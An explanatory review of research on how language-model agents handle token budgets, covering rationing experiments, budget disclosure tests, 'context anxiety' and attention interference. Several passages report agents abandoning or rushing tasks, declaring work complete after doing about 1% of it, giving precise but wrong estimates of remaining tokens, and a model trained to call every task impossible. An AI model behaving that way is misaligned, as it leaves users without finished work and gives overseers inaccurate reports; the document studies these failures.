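Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested whether language models adapt their reasoning as the theory predicts, even though their training had not explicitly penalized them for computation. They gave models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families 3,000 puzzles. Each puzzle had three to 16 variables, two of which determined an output according to a known rule, and the model had to work out which two from a list of trials.

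A model can test each pair of variables against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate pairs that don't fit. Suppose the output is on only when both variables are on. Then a trial with the output on and variable 3 off rules out every pair that includes variable 3. Elimination is less powerful if the output is on when exactly one of the two variables is on, because the same trial rules out a pair containing variable 3 only if the other variable is also off.

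With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables grew, they moved towards elimination, but much less for "exactly one" rules, where the Qwen models barely moved at all. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from long reasoning itself.

The shift is consistent with sensitivity to how much effort a strategy takes, but the experiment imposed no budget, so the models had no need to save any. They may instead have learned from human-written solutions that elimination suits long lists. The number of variables and trials accounted for only a modest part of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16). Another language model classified the strategies, and its labels matched human labels 86% of the time.

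In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of five, ten or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for each exam. The prompt stated the budget and the points for each question, and the models could answer in any order. The researchers shuffled the questions and varied the points, which makes it possible to tell whether a model rationed its tokens or simply ran out.

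The models behaved much more as if they were working until the tokens ran out. They put less effort into later questions, and the correlation between effort and position strengthened from −0.17 in five-question exams to −0.48 in 20-question exams. The correlation between effort and points was zero with five questions and 0.11 with 20. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on about as many questions in a 20-question exam (4.7) as in a ten-question exam (4.5).

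To see which questions were worth the tokens, Fan and colleagues had each model attempt every question separately with a large token budget, then ranked the questions by points per token. In the exams, the models' choices matched this ranking no better than chance, and the models used about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the large budget. When easy questions carried the most points but came last, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when those questions came first.

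Asking the models to plan their token use helped them cover more of the exam. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models worked on 54% of questions, up from 40%. They spread their tokens more evenly but still did not favour the questions worth more.

These exams involved no tools, and most of the models were small. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both on plain reasoning and as agents. Each contest had six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. One budget covered all six, set at 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit. They compared each model's score with that of the best allocation they could construct from its results on single problems.

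That allocation beat the model's average score in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Without tools, the gap averaged 1.16 correct answers out of six. This comparison overstates how badly the models planned, because the researchers chose the allocation after seeing which attempts had succeeded. An equal split requires no such knowledge, and with the looser budget and no tools, it would have beaten the model's own choices for at least three of the six models.

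The agents had a running count of the actions they had used and those remaining, and some used their budgets well. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the best allocation on mathematics with the tighter budget, with 4.46 correct answers, but fell 37% short on programming. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Hy-3, never substantially changed their strategy in response to new evidence.

In a follow-up with three models, Wang and colleagues required the agent to try every problem once before returning to any of them. Programming scores rose for all three models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10. The rule did not reliably help on other tasks, and Hy-3's abstract reasoning score fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule works for programming because running the code soon shows whether an attempt is promising, while a first look at an abstract puzzle may not.

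Agents can also misallocate tokens within a single task. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) compares how much different kinds of help add at intermediate points in coding tasks. When the task was to write a single function, tokens that brought in information helped four to more than 20 times as much as tokens used for further computation. An agent that could get the information itself should keep shifting tokens towards it until an extra token helped equally in either use. Yet three of the models asked for feedback, which produced only a small gain, at 63% to 100% of these points. Feedback takes few tokens, so asking for it is not always a mistake, but asking at almost every point suggests that the models do so out of habit.

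Language models may still be able to ration. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Qi and Sun (2026) treat rationing as a skill to train. They give the model a budget for a set of problems, stop it when it reaches the limit and reward its total score.

### When a smaller budget does no harm

A larger budget can never hurt a perfect planner, because the planner can leave the extra tokens unused. An agent that does worse with a larger budget is not planning well.

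Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, found a clear case in small models that call functions, which are the commands a program makes available to a model. Each of 200 tasks offered between two and four functions, and the model had to choose one and fill in its details. Qi told the model how many tokens it could use for reasoning and cut it off at that number. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the three models:

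| Reasoning tokens allowed | Correct | Chose the wrong function | Invented a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 30.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 28.0% | 18.0% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 32.5% | 20.0% |

In most of the remaining errors, the model chose the right function but got the details wrong. It needed only a few words of reasoning to identify the right function, and further reasoning tended to lead it away from that choice. In one weather task, it chose correctly with 32 tokens, but with 256 it called "photosynthesis.process", a function that did not exist.

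A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, rising from 40.5% to 82.5% with 32 tokens and falling to 18% with 256. The third model, Phi-3-mini, also did best with 32 tokens, but it still scored higher with longer budgets than without reasoning. It often stopped on its own, while the Qwen models used all the tokens they were given.

The tight limit therefore helped by stopping the reasoning before it went wrong, much as having few shots helped poor players in the slingshot game. Qi's result comes from small, older models and short tasks, so it gives little reason to expect today's strongest agents to work better with 32 tokens of reasoning.

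In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and a fourth colleague (2026) describe a simulation in which they gave five small language models a reserve of "energy". Every token a model wrote used energy, and larger models used more per token. The models earned energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation called jobs, and dropped out if they had none left. In some runs each model's goal was to maximise its own energy, and in others it was to maximise the group's.

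Hansen and colleagues then created scarcity by cutting the number of jobs per round from 12 to six. In the competitive version, the three smallest models still lasted all 30 rounds and earned more than they spent. One of the two larger models lasted nine rounds on average instead of 14, and the other lasted seven instead of five.

In the cooperative version, two of the smallest models became more efficient. Nemotron-3-Nano went from earning 0.91 units of energy per unit used to 1.27, and Qwen3.5-4B went from 0.86 to 1.28. Both attempted more of the hard, high-reward jobs and got more of them right. They also used less energy deciding what to do, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list made good jobs easier to find. The third small model did slightly worse and dropped out in 60% of runs instead of 40%.

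Jobs were scarce here, but the price per token stayed the same. The scarcity was also mild, since six jobs were still enough for five models to have one each. The improvements could partly be luck, because each version had only five runs and the results varied widely between them. But the lower spending is again probably structural, because a model with fewer options has less to read and compare.

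### Running without the cut-off

If a cut-off causes poor results, removing it should improve them. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, tried this with agents that had to process millions of items, for example by deciding whether each document was written by a person or a language model. Each agent had ten hours and five million tokens. That was about one or two tokens per item, too few for the agent to examine every item itself, so it had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small program or a specialised model. It could check its remaining budget at any time.

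Ten models each attempted three tasks twice. In 48 of the 60 runs, the model did clearly worse than when it answered a sample of items one by one. The software stopped 21 runs at the token limit, and in eight of those the model had not delivered the required answer file. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol mentioned watching the budget in its reasoning, then started a script that labelled thousands of items through paid calls and soon used up the budget.

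Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 stopped runs with the same stated budget but no cut-off. Some results improved a lot. In detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929, higher than when it judged documents one by one. GPT 5.6 Sol's rose from 0.5 to 0.8. But with the repeats in place of the original runs, 47 of the 60 still fell clearly short, compared with 48 before.

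The cut-off therefore seriously harmed some runs but does not explain most of the shortfall. In 39 of the original runs, the agent ended the run itself. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once read the first 49 lines of a file, ignored a notice that there were more, answered those 49 items and declared the job complete after using about 1% of its budget.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated only the runs that had hit the limit, many of which had gone badly, so some would probably have improved by chance. The agents also still had the original budget in their instructions and may have economised because of it. Lifting the cut-off shows the effect of enforcing a budget, but measuring the effect of telling agents about it requires a separate test, such as the placebo-controlled budget experiment in the next section.

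### What carries over without any psychology

Some effects of a tight budget follow from arithmetic alone, so they apply to any agent. The agent runs out sooner and loses whatever it left until last, even if it doesn't plan or know the limit. Running the important checks early reduces the damage.

An agent has to plan well to skip the least valuable checks first, abandon tasks that aren't worth the tokens they need, and stop when more tokens wouldn't help. Current models do these things unevenly, so the shadow price is more useful for working out what an agent should do than for predicting what it will do. If an agent plans well but skips a check the developer wants, the developer can get the agent to run it by reducing the tokens the check needs or giving it more weight in the objective.

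Neither a cut-off nor a high shadow price gives an agent a reason to ignore useful information that it already has and could use with almost none of its budget. If agents with small budgets ignore such information more often than agents with large budgets facing the same choice, the explanation must be how the model responds to the shortage.

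## Whether agents notice a budget and how training shapes their response

People who run short of money usually find out quickly, because a card stops working or they can't pay a bill, but a language model gets no such signal. A budget can therefore change how the model approaches its work only if the input contains information about the budget, or if training has left the model with habits suited to a limit.

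### Announcing a budget

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of enforcing a budget from the effect of disclosing it. In 5,835 runs, open models repaired short Python programs. On each turn the model submitted a complete corrected program, and the software ran hidden tests and reported how many passed.

The main experiment used 136 programs and five conditions, with four runs per program in each condition. The budget was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. In the placebo condition, the researchers enforced the budget but didn't state it in the prompt. They instead added an unrelated sentence describing the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations.

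| Condition | Sentence added to the prompt | Cap enforced? | Runs that fixed the program | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated only | The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Silent cap | None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Silent cap with placebo | Unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| Announced cap | The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

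The silent cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. It also reduced the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179, because many of the uncapped runs continued for a long time without making progress. This effect is structural because the model had no information about the cap, which ended 253 of the 544 runs.

The success rate was 4.4 points higher with an announced cap than with a silent one, but the placebo raised it by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 10.5). Compared with the placebo, announcing the cap changed the success rate by −2.8 points (interval −6.2 to +0.7), which is consistent with a small harm or no effect, but with hardly any benefit. Without the placebo, Nabi and colleagues would probably have concluded that agents do better when they know their budget.

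Other ways of disclosing the budget did no better. With a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens, the announcement did 4.2 points worse than the placebo. In a smaller set of runs, the success rate was 58.0% with a countdown on every turn and 58.7% with a neutral message in the same place. Telling the model to plan its work made no clear difference, nor did warning it that exceeding the budget would end the attempt immediately.

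It isn't clear why an unrelated sentence helped so much. Nabi and colleagues suspect that any addition to the prompt shifts the model's output, but they tested only one placebo, and its mention of an evaluation may have affected the result.

The experiment was narrow. The main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is small by current standards, and the researchers ran it in a compressed form on ordinary processors. They had planned to test a leading commercial model on larger software projects but couldn't afford the computing. A second, even smaller model fixed 11.1% of programs when it had no cap and none when it had one.

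The task also gave the model few ways to use the information. An agent with two attempts can write less or think harder on each one, but this agent had no side checks to drop or steps to reorder. It is still unclear whether announcing the budget helps when an agent has more choices.

### Showing an agent what remains

A web search agent can adapt more, because it decides what to look up and when to stop. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Gemini 2.5 Pro hard questions from the BrowseComp test. It had a search tool and a page-reading tool, each with its own limit on calls.

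Raising the agent's limit from 30 to 100 calls per tool increased its average number of searches only from 13.77 to 14.24, and its accuracy only from 10.5% to 12.6%. The higher limit had little effect on its behaviour because most runs ended when the model had settled on an answer or got stuck.

Liu and colleagues then added a tracker, which inserted the number of calls used and remaining after every tool result. With a limit of ten calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about the same as the original agent reached with 100. The tracked agent made slightly more searches than the untracked one with the same limit (8.48 versus 7.87). With 100 calls, the tracker raised accuracy to 14.6%. It also helped two other models, and the gains across three sets of questions ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 points.

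These results seem to contradict the coding experiment, but the tracker gave the model instructions as well as its remaining budget. The first turn included advice on how to search with a large or small budget remaining, and each later update included an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. Liu and colleagues did not test a placebo, so the advice, the encouragement or the extra text itself may have produced some of the gain. A count of remaining searches may also be more useful than a count of tokens, because an agent can plan to make three more searches but has only a rough idea of how many tokens its next attempt will take.

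Some models respond to a stated budget, but in the wrong places. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has 304 tasks in which every action has a price and the agent has a stated budget. For instance, a keyword search costs 18 units and a call to a separate research agent costs 260. In 115 of the tasks, the cheap sources don't contain the answer, so the agent has to pay for deeper research. In another 72, an ordinary search is enough.

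On the tasks that required research, the full route to an answer took about 322 units. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202 units, which was too small, and 370 and 644, which were large enough. It spent any of its budget on research in none of the 115 tasks with the smallest budget, one with the middle budget and three with the largest. In most runs it used no tools.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made a different mistake, spending more as its budget grew even on tasks that needed only a cheap search. Its average spending on these tasks was 116 units with a budget of 90, 191 with a budget of 240, and 248 with a budget of 480. With the largest budget, it bought research on 19.4% of them, up from 1.4%. Under the rationing rule, a larger budget is no reason to buy research when the agent already has the answer. Gemini wasted its larger budget much as the rich slingshot players wasted their extra shots.

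Wu and colleagues ran each task only once at each budget, and the two groups of tasks come from different question sets. Even so, their results show that an agent can stay within its budget without using the budget to make decisions. GPT-5.4 used few resources mainly because it gave up or guessed early.

### Estimating how much a task will take

Even an agent with an accurate count of its remaining tokens has to estimate how many its work will take to know whether it has enough. An agent may start work it can't finish if it underestimates the tokens needed, or stop when it could have continued if it underestimates the tokens it has left.

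Models usually underestimate how many tokens they will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their token use on 500 real software problems. The models could look through the code and run commands before predicting. All eight tended to predict too little, especially for input tokens, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39.

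Token use is hard to predict partly because it varies from run to run. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same problem four times, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest. Even a well-calibrated agent could therefore predict only a range.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for such a range throughout the task. They first let each agent work without a budget and recorded the run. They then showed the same model its progress up to each turn and asked how much more it would need, or whether it could no longer finish within a given limit. Because the questions were separate from the work, answering them didn't use up the agent's tokens.

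Five models were tested on block-pushing puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates that were too low outnumbered those that were too high. The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth.

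The models' warnings were useful when they came. Ending a run as soon as the model flagged it as impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

Lin and colleagues also found that training can improve these judgements. On the puzzles, only 25.5% of a small Qwen model's judgements about whether it could finish were correct. After training on worked examples, about 90% were correct. The model found it harder to estimate the amount. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, its range included the true figure only 47% of the time.

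Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed completely. In some cases the model learned to declare every task impossible, including those it could finish. The reward alone produced this habit, since the model's resources had not changed.

### Context anxiety

If underestimating N were the only error, agents would mostly notice they were running out of tokens too late to do anything about it. But developers have also reported agents hurrying to finish with plenty of tokens left, which they call "context anxiety". The term describes behaviour, and whether representations of emotion concepts become active when tokens run low is a separate question.

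Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, in September 2025 to use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed its context window was almost full, even if it wasn't. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave these wrong estimates as very precise figures.

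The model also wrote many notes, particularly when its context window was short or nearly full, and sometimes used more tokens for summaries than for solving the problem. When the engineers relied on these notes instead of Devin's own memory system, performance fell because the notes left out details of the task that the model later needed.

Instructions at the start of the prompt were not enough to stop the model wrapping up early, so Cognition repeated them at the end. It got better results by turning on a version of the model with a one-million-token window and capping use at 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally. Its real limit had not grown, but it never came close to the end of its nominal window.

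Cognition's account is useful as a description by engineers who watched many long runs, but Cognition doesn't report how often the model took shortcuts, how far off its estimates were, or how much the larger nominal window helped.

Anthropic later reported the same behaviour in its own work. Its engineering post about building applications with long-running agents explains that compaction wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still rush to finish. The engineers had to clear the context window and give the work to a fresh agent with written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped behaving this way, so they dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, describing the behaviour as gone in Opus 4.5 and the resets as "dead weight".

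Anthropic treats this as an improvement in the model, but the input may have changed too. Sonnet 4.5 is on Anthropic's short list of models that receive a token count, and Opus 4.5 is not. Without rates or a test that adds the count to Opus 4.5, there is no way to tell how much of the difference is due to the count.

### Measuring it

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure how often models give up because they expect to run out of room. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the researchers could make the puzzle longer without changing its rules. Their 270 puzzles needed between 7 and 4,095 moves.

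A panel of language models checked the reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete. The researchers could then separate cases where a model gave up because of the task's length from cases where it tried and got the answer wrong.

| Model | Share of failures in which it gave up for lack of room |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
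| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks near the bottom here, although it is the model that troubled Cognition and Anthropic. Solving a single puzzle may produce different behaviour from working for several hours while tool results fill the context window. The results at least show that models without a running count of their tokens can have the problem too.

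Igbinedion and colleagues also asked each model to estimate how many tokens its solution used. The estimates were about 24% too high when the reasoning contained complaints about length and 19% too low otherwise, in line with the usual tendency to underestimate. After controlling for the model and the number of disks, runs with such complaints were less accurate, and the successful ones used 54% more tokens.

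The researchers conclude that overestimating the work helps cause the anxiety. But they asked for the estimate after the model had finished, so a model that had just written about the task's length might give a higher figure for that reason alone. Some of the caution was also reasonable. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the longest puzzle needs about 41,000 tokens before any reasoning, which is a large part of the 60,000 to 128,000 that Igbinedion and colleagues give as typical limits.

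More recent models behave in a related way. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models decide when to replace parts of their conversation with a summary. The models worked on questions about US government finances and on machine learning competitions. Their input showed how full the context window was, and they were instructed to consider summarising once it was 85% full.

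Most of the models waited until about that point. When the researchers removed the instruction, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary when its 128,000-token window was only 29% full, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so at 16%. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 40% of a 256,000-token window. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less. With windows of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about eight points lower than when the software summarised the conversation automatically.

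When explicitly warned that its 64,000-token window was nearly full, Opus 5.5 usually gave a final answer, although it could have made room with a summary and continued. The other models mostly summarised.

Devoto and colleagues also call summarising too soon context anxiety, but it isn't clearly the same as abandoning a task, because an agent can keep working after it summarises but not after it submits an answer. A shorter conversation can also be easier to work with and uses fewer tokens. With a window of 32,000 tokens, Kimi processed 41% fewer input tokens than with automatic summaries and scored slightly higher. Opus 5.5's early summaries didn't noticeably lower its score either.

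### Three possible causes

Language models learn from human writing, which includes exam answers that end in a hurry, rushed reports and stories about deadlines. A low number in a countdown may make that kind of text more likely. A model could therefore start to write like someone short of time by imitation, without calculating what it could do with the remaining tokens.

The fine-tuning experiment by Igbinedion and colleagues gives some support to the idea that models learn context anxiety by imitating human writing. They collected correct solutions, removed those that contained worries about length, and trained a model on the rest. Context anxiety fell by more than half, and accuracy was higher than after training on all the correct solutions. So a model can pick up or lose the habit from its training examples, but this doesn't show that the habit originally came from ordinary human writing.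 Its disappearance in Opus 4.5 isn't decisive either, because later training can suppress something a model learned by imitation.

Reinforcement learning offers a second explanation. Developers often want shorter outputs, and one way to get them is to subtract a charge for every token:

reward = s − λn

Here s is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, n is the number of tokens it uses, and λ is the penalty per token. If p(n) is the chance of success with n tokens, training pushes the agent towards the n at which p′(n) = λ, so λ acts like the shadow price of a tight budget.

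Suppose that rerunning the tests takes 2,000 tokens and raises the chance of success by two percentage points. If training gives a reward of 1 for success and subtracts 0.00002 for each token used, rerunning the tests adds 0.02 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.04, so the agent learns to skip them. The habit can persist after training, even when the agent has a million tokens to spare and gains nothing by saving them.

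Even when token use isn't penalized, training can also teach an agent to rush if a run that reaches its limit earns no reward. Suppose an agent's current answer has an 80% chance of being right, and another check would raise that to 82%. If the check has probability q of pushing the run to its limit, checking is worthwhile only when 0.82(1 − q) > 0.80, so stopping is better once q exceeds about 2.4%. Over many runs, the agent could learn to finish whenever the conversation gets long or a countdown gets low, even when continuing is safe.

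According to Devoto and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs in training, and this may be why it summarises so early. The suggestion is reasonable, and misjudging the space left can't easily explain the behaviour, because the model had an accurate indicator of how full its context window was. But Devoto and colleagues don't know how the other three models were trained, and one of those summarised even earlier. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with the penalty and one without.

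The remaining explanation is that the agent plans sensibly but has the wrong numbers. If it estimates that 5,000 tokens remain and that the next step will take 8,000, wrapping up is sensible given those estimates, even if it actually has 100,000 left. Cognition's observation that Sonnet 4.5 underestimated its remaining tokens fits this explanation well. The studies of token use fit it less well, because agents that underestimate how many tokens a task needs should take on too much work. However, an agent could underestimate both the tokens it needs and the tokens it has left.

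Opus 5.5's response to the warning is harder to explain as planning, because the agent finished early even though the warning was accurate and a summary would have let it continue. It may have judged that it already had enough evidence to answer, but the study doesn't report how often those answers were right.

### What a false budget would reveal

The three explanations are easier to tell apart when the budget in the agent's input is false. A developer can state a low limit without enforcing it, or state a high limit and enforce a lower one. If two agents have the same real limit and neither has reached it, any difference between them must come from the information they received.

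| Explanation | Agent is told it has less than it does | Agent is told it has more than it does | Other prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people near a deadline | Rushes to finish | Works normally until the real limit ends the run | Urgent wording matters even if the number stays the same |
| Training with a price on tokens | Stays as brief as before | Stays as brief as before | Remains brief when told that there is no limit |
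| Training with cut-offs and a countdown | Rushes once the countdown is low | Works normally until the real limit ends the run | Reacts less to an unfamiliar form of countdown |
| Sensible planning on a wrong estimate | Skips only what doesn't fit or isn't worth its tokens | Starts work that it can't finish | Stops rushing when it receives accurate figures |

These predictions are for each cause acting alone, but several could act at once in a real agent. An agent trained with cut-offs but no countdown would also behave differently. Its only clue to a coming cut-off would be the length of the conversation, so it would rush at the length where cut-offs usually came in training, whatever the stated budget.

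Cognition's remedy is a false budget of the second kind, since the model's nominal window was five times larger than the engineers let it use. The rushing stopped, which is evidence that neither a fixed penalty per token nor a habit tied to conversation length was the main cause. The result doesn't distinguish between imitation, a learned response to a countdown and sensible planning, because any of them would lead to less rushing when the limit appeared further away.

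Nabi and colleagues included a test of the first kind, a condition that stated a budget of 1,532 tokens without enforcing it. Runs used 9,281 tokens on average, about six times the stated limit and only 8% less than when the prompt didn't mention a budget, so the model wasn't planning around the stated figure. The success rate was 2.9 points higher, but there was no uncapped placebo to show whether any other sentence would have had the same effect.

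This result is weaker evidence against rushing than it looks, because a model had little opportunity to wrap up. The software kept prompting it for another attempt until the program passed or the run reached a limit, and it could end the run early only by replying three times without any code. It also had good reason to disregard the 1,532-token limit after passing it without consequence.

A better test would give the agent a real chance to stop. A researcher could save a coding agent's conversation just after the agent makes a fix, then continue from that point many times with no cut-off, changing only the number of tokens the countdown shows. Suppose rerunning the tests takes 1,000 tokens and writing the final report takes 500. The countdown could show 100,000, 5,000 or 1,200.

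An agent that plans well and values the tests would run them with 100,000 or 5,000 tokens left, since either is ample for both the tests and the report. With 1,200 left, it would have to choose between them. An agent that skips the tests at 5,000 but not at 100,000 is reacting to the low number, since it still has enough tokens to run them. If an agent behaves the same way at all three figures, the countdown isn't affecting it, and any skipped tests are more likely due to a habit from training.

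Rewording the countdown while keeping the same figures would help separate imitation from a response learned in training. Some runs should also have an unrelated message in place of the countdown, because in the coding experiment an unrelated sentence made more difference than the budget did.

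## Limited working memory compared with context and attention limits

A low countdown may lead an agent to skip its tests but leave its reasoning as good as before, in which case it imposes no bandwidth tax. In people, the explanation for this tax relies on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at once. Language models have several limits that resemble working memory, but most work differently.

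### What the bandwidth tax requires

Suppose a tenant who is short of rent is trying to solve a puzzle. For worry about the rent to lower her score, it has to take up some of the limited working memory she needs for the puzzle. The worry also has to be involuntary, because if she could choose when to think about the rent, she could wait until she had finished.

Typical estimates put human working memory at three or four items, according to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache. They also describe a narrower bottleneck, in which the brain can give full conscious attention to only one thing at a time. Someone absorbed in one thing may miss another or perceive it hundreds of milliseconds late. If the tenant has to keep track of three shapes to solve the puzzle, even one thought about the rent leaves her very little working memory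 to spare.

Worry also comes back by itself, because the brain stays active when nothing prompts it. But a heavy load doesn't always cause worry or poor performance. The review *Informational stress in cognitive systems* (Asriyan and Gevorgyan, 2026) separates the demands on a person from the stress those demands may cause, which depends partly on how the person judges them. People can also keep performing well under heavy demands by making more effort, and become fatigued later. A short test could therefore miss a real mental burden, which may be one reason for the mixed results in people.

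### Layers, context and attention

Almost all current language models are transformers, in which every token passes through the same stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and other components then process the result. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token.

The number of layers limits how much a model can compute before it has to write something down. But writing a sentence about its budget doesn't reduce the computation available for later tokens, because they still pass through the same number of layers.

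A context window works quite differently from human working memory. Earlier text stays available word for word until the window fills up, so adding a countdown doesn't push out the user's instructions. A person has to keep repeating a phone number to remember it, whereas a model can retrieve one that appeared 50,000 tokens earlier.

Attention is a better candidate for a shared store. A head gives every available token a score s, then converts the scores into weights:

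weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

These weights add up to one, so a head can give more weight to one token only by giving less to others. If one relevant token scores eight points higher than n other tokens with equal scores, its weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + n), or about 2,981/(2,981 + n).

| Other tokens (n) | Weight of the relevant token | Score advantage needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
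| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

This loss of weight in longer texts is called attention dilution. Trained models do much better than the example suggests, partly because the score advantage the relevant token needs grows slowly. It needs only 2.3 more points for each tenfold increase in text, and a head can learn to produce larger score differences. The other tokens also don't all score the same. If 99,000 of the 100,000 score five points lower than the remaining 1,000, the relevant token's weight is 0.64 instead of 0.03. Models also have many heads in many layers, so a token that gets little weight in one head can get more in another. Even a small weight can be enough, because the contributions of thousands of irrelevant tokens partly cancel out.

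Dilution does not depend on what the extra text is about. If a countdown takes up 2,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context, it lowers the relevant token's weight by about 1% in the single-head example, as would any other 2,000 tokens with the same scores. A countdown showing almost nothing left takes no more weight than one showing plenty, unless the model has learned to score the two differently.

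### Interference from similar information

Similar information can impair retrieval more than length alone. Interference occurs when an item is harder to retrieve because similar items are held alongside it. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information gets in the way of newer information, as when someone who has just changed their password keeps typing the old one.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models for this. Each model received a stream of updates to as many as 46 categories. The value for "visual art" might start as Braque, change to Pollock, then to Basquiat, and end as seascape, with updates to "tools" and "landform" mixed in. Each category had between three and 400 values. At the end, the model had to give the latest value for every category.

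The models ranged from 600 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to more than 600 billion, and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, while the length of the context window made no measurable difference. Most wrong answers were old values from the right category, although models also made up values when there were very many updates.

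Wang and Sun also kept the stream the same length and varied only the number of categories the model had to report, so the length of the text can't explain any change in accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when reporting two categories but got less than 5% right when reporting all 46.

The researchers describe this as a working memory limit partly because people with more working memory resist proactive interference better. The models' performance also declined in a similar way whether the researchers added more values, more categories or more words to each value, as if all three used up one resource. This is only weak evidence, though, since different bottlenecks can produce the same curve.

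People and models also differ on this kind of task. In the human studies that Wang and Sun cite, accuracy levels off after a certain amount of interference, and people do better when told to forget the old items. Telling the models to forget all previous updates to a category raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points with 100 updates, and many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange that made the earlier updates look like a finished task. It consisted of a question about the current values, an invented answer, and a new request. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it did with 30 to 45 without the exchange.

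Newer models still have the problem, but to very different degrees. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Across all levels of difficulty, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 and GPT-5 scored 99, out of a maximum of about 188.

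OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored only 22, although it recalled the first value in each category perfectly even with 300 values. A model would score 22 if it answered everything correctly with three values and nothing correctly with ten or more. Interference might cause such a sudden collapse, but so could a problem with running the test or grading the answers.

Chattaraj and Raj argue against a single memory capacity because models that recalled the first value well did not reliably recall the latest value well. The correlation between the two was only 0.21. With 39 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.5, so some shared capacity remains possible.

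The cause may be how attention works. *Learning to Forget* (2026) notes that in the standard design, every stored token takes part in every attention computation, and nothing selectively switches off the outdated ones. A coding agent that has edited the same file ten times may have ten versions of it in context, nine of which are outdated. It can avoid the problem by opening the file again or running a short program that finds the latest value.

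None of this amounts to a bandwidth tax, because interference comes from similar items, and the tenant's rent is nothing like the shapes in her puzzle. The fixed-length test is closer to her situation. Llama 4 Maverick had to report two categories from a stream that also contained updates to 44 others, and these irrelevant updates had almost no effect on its performance.

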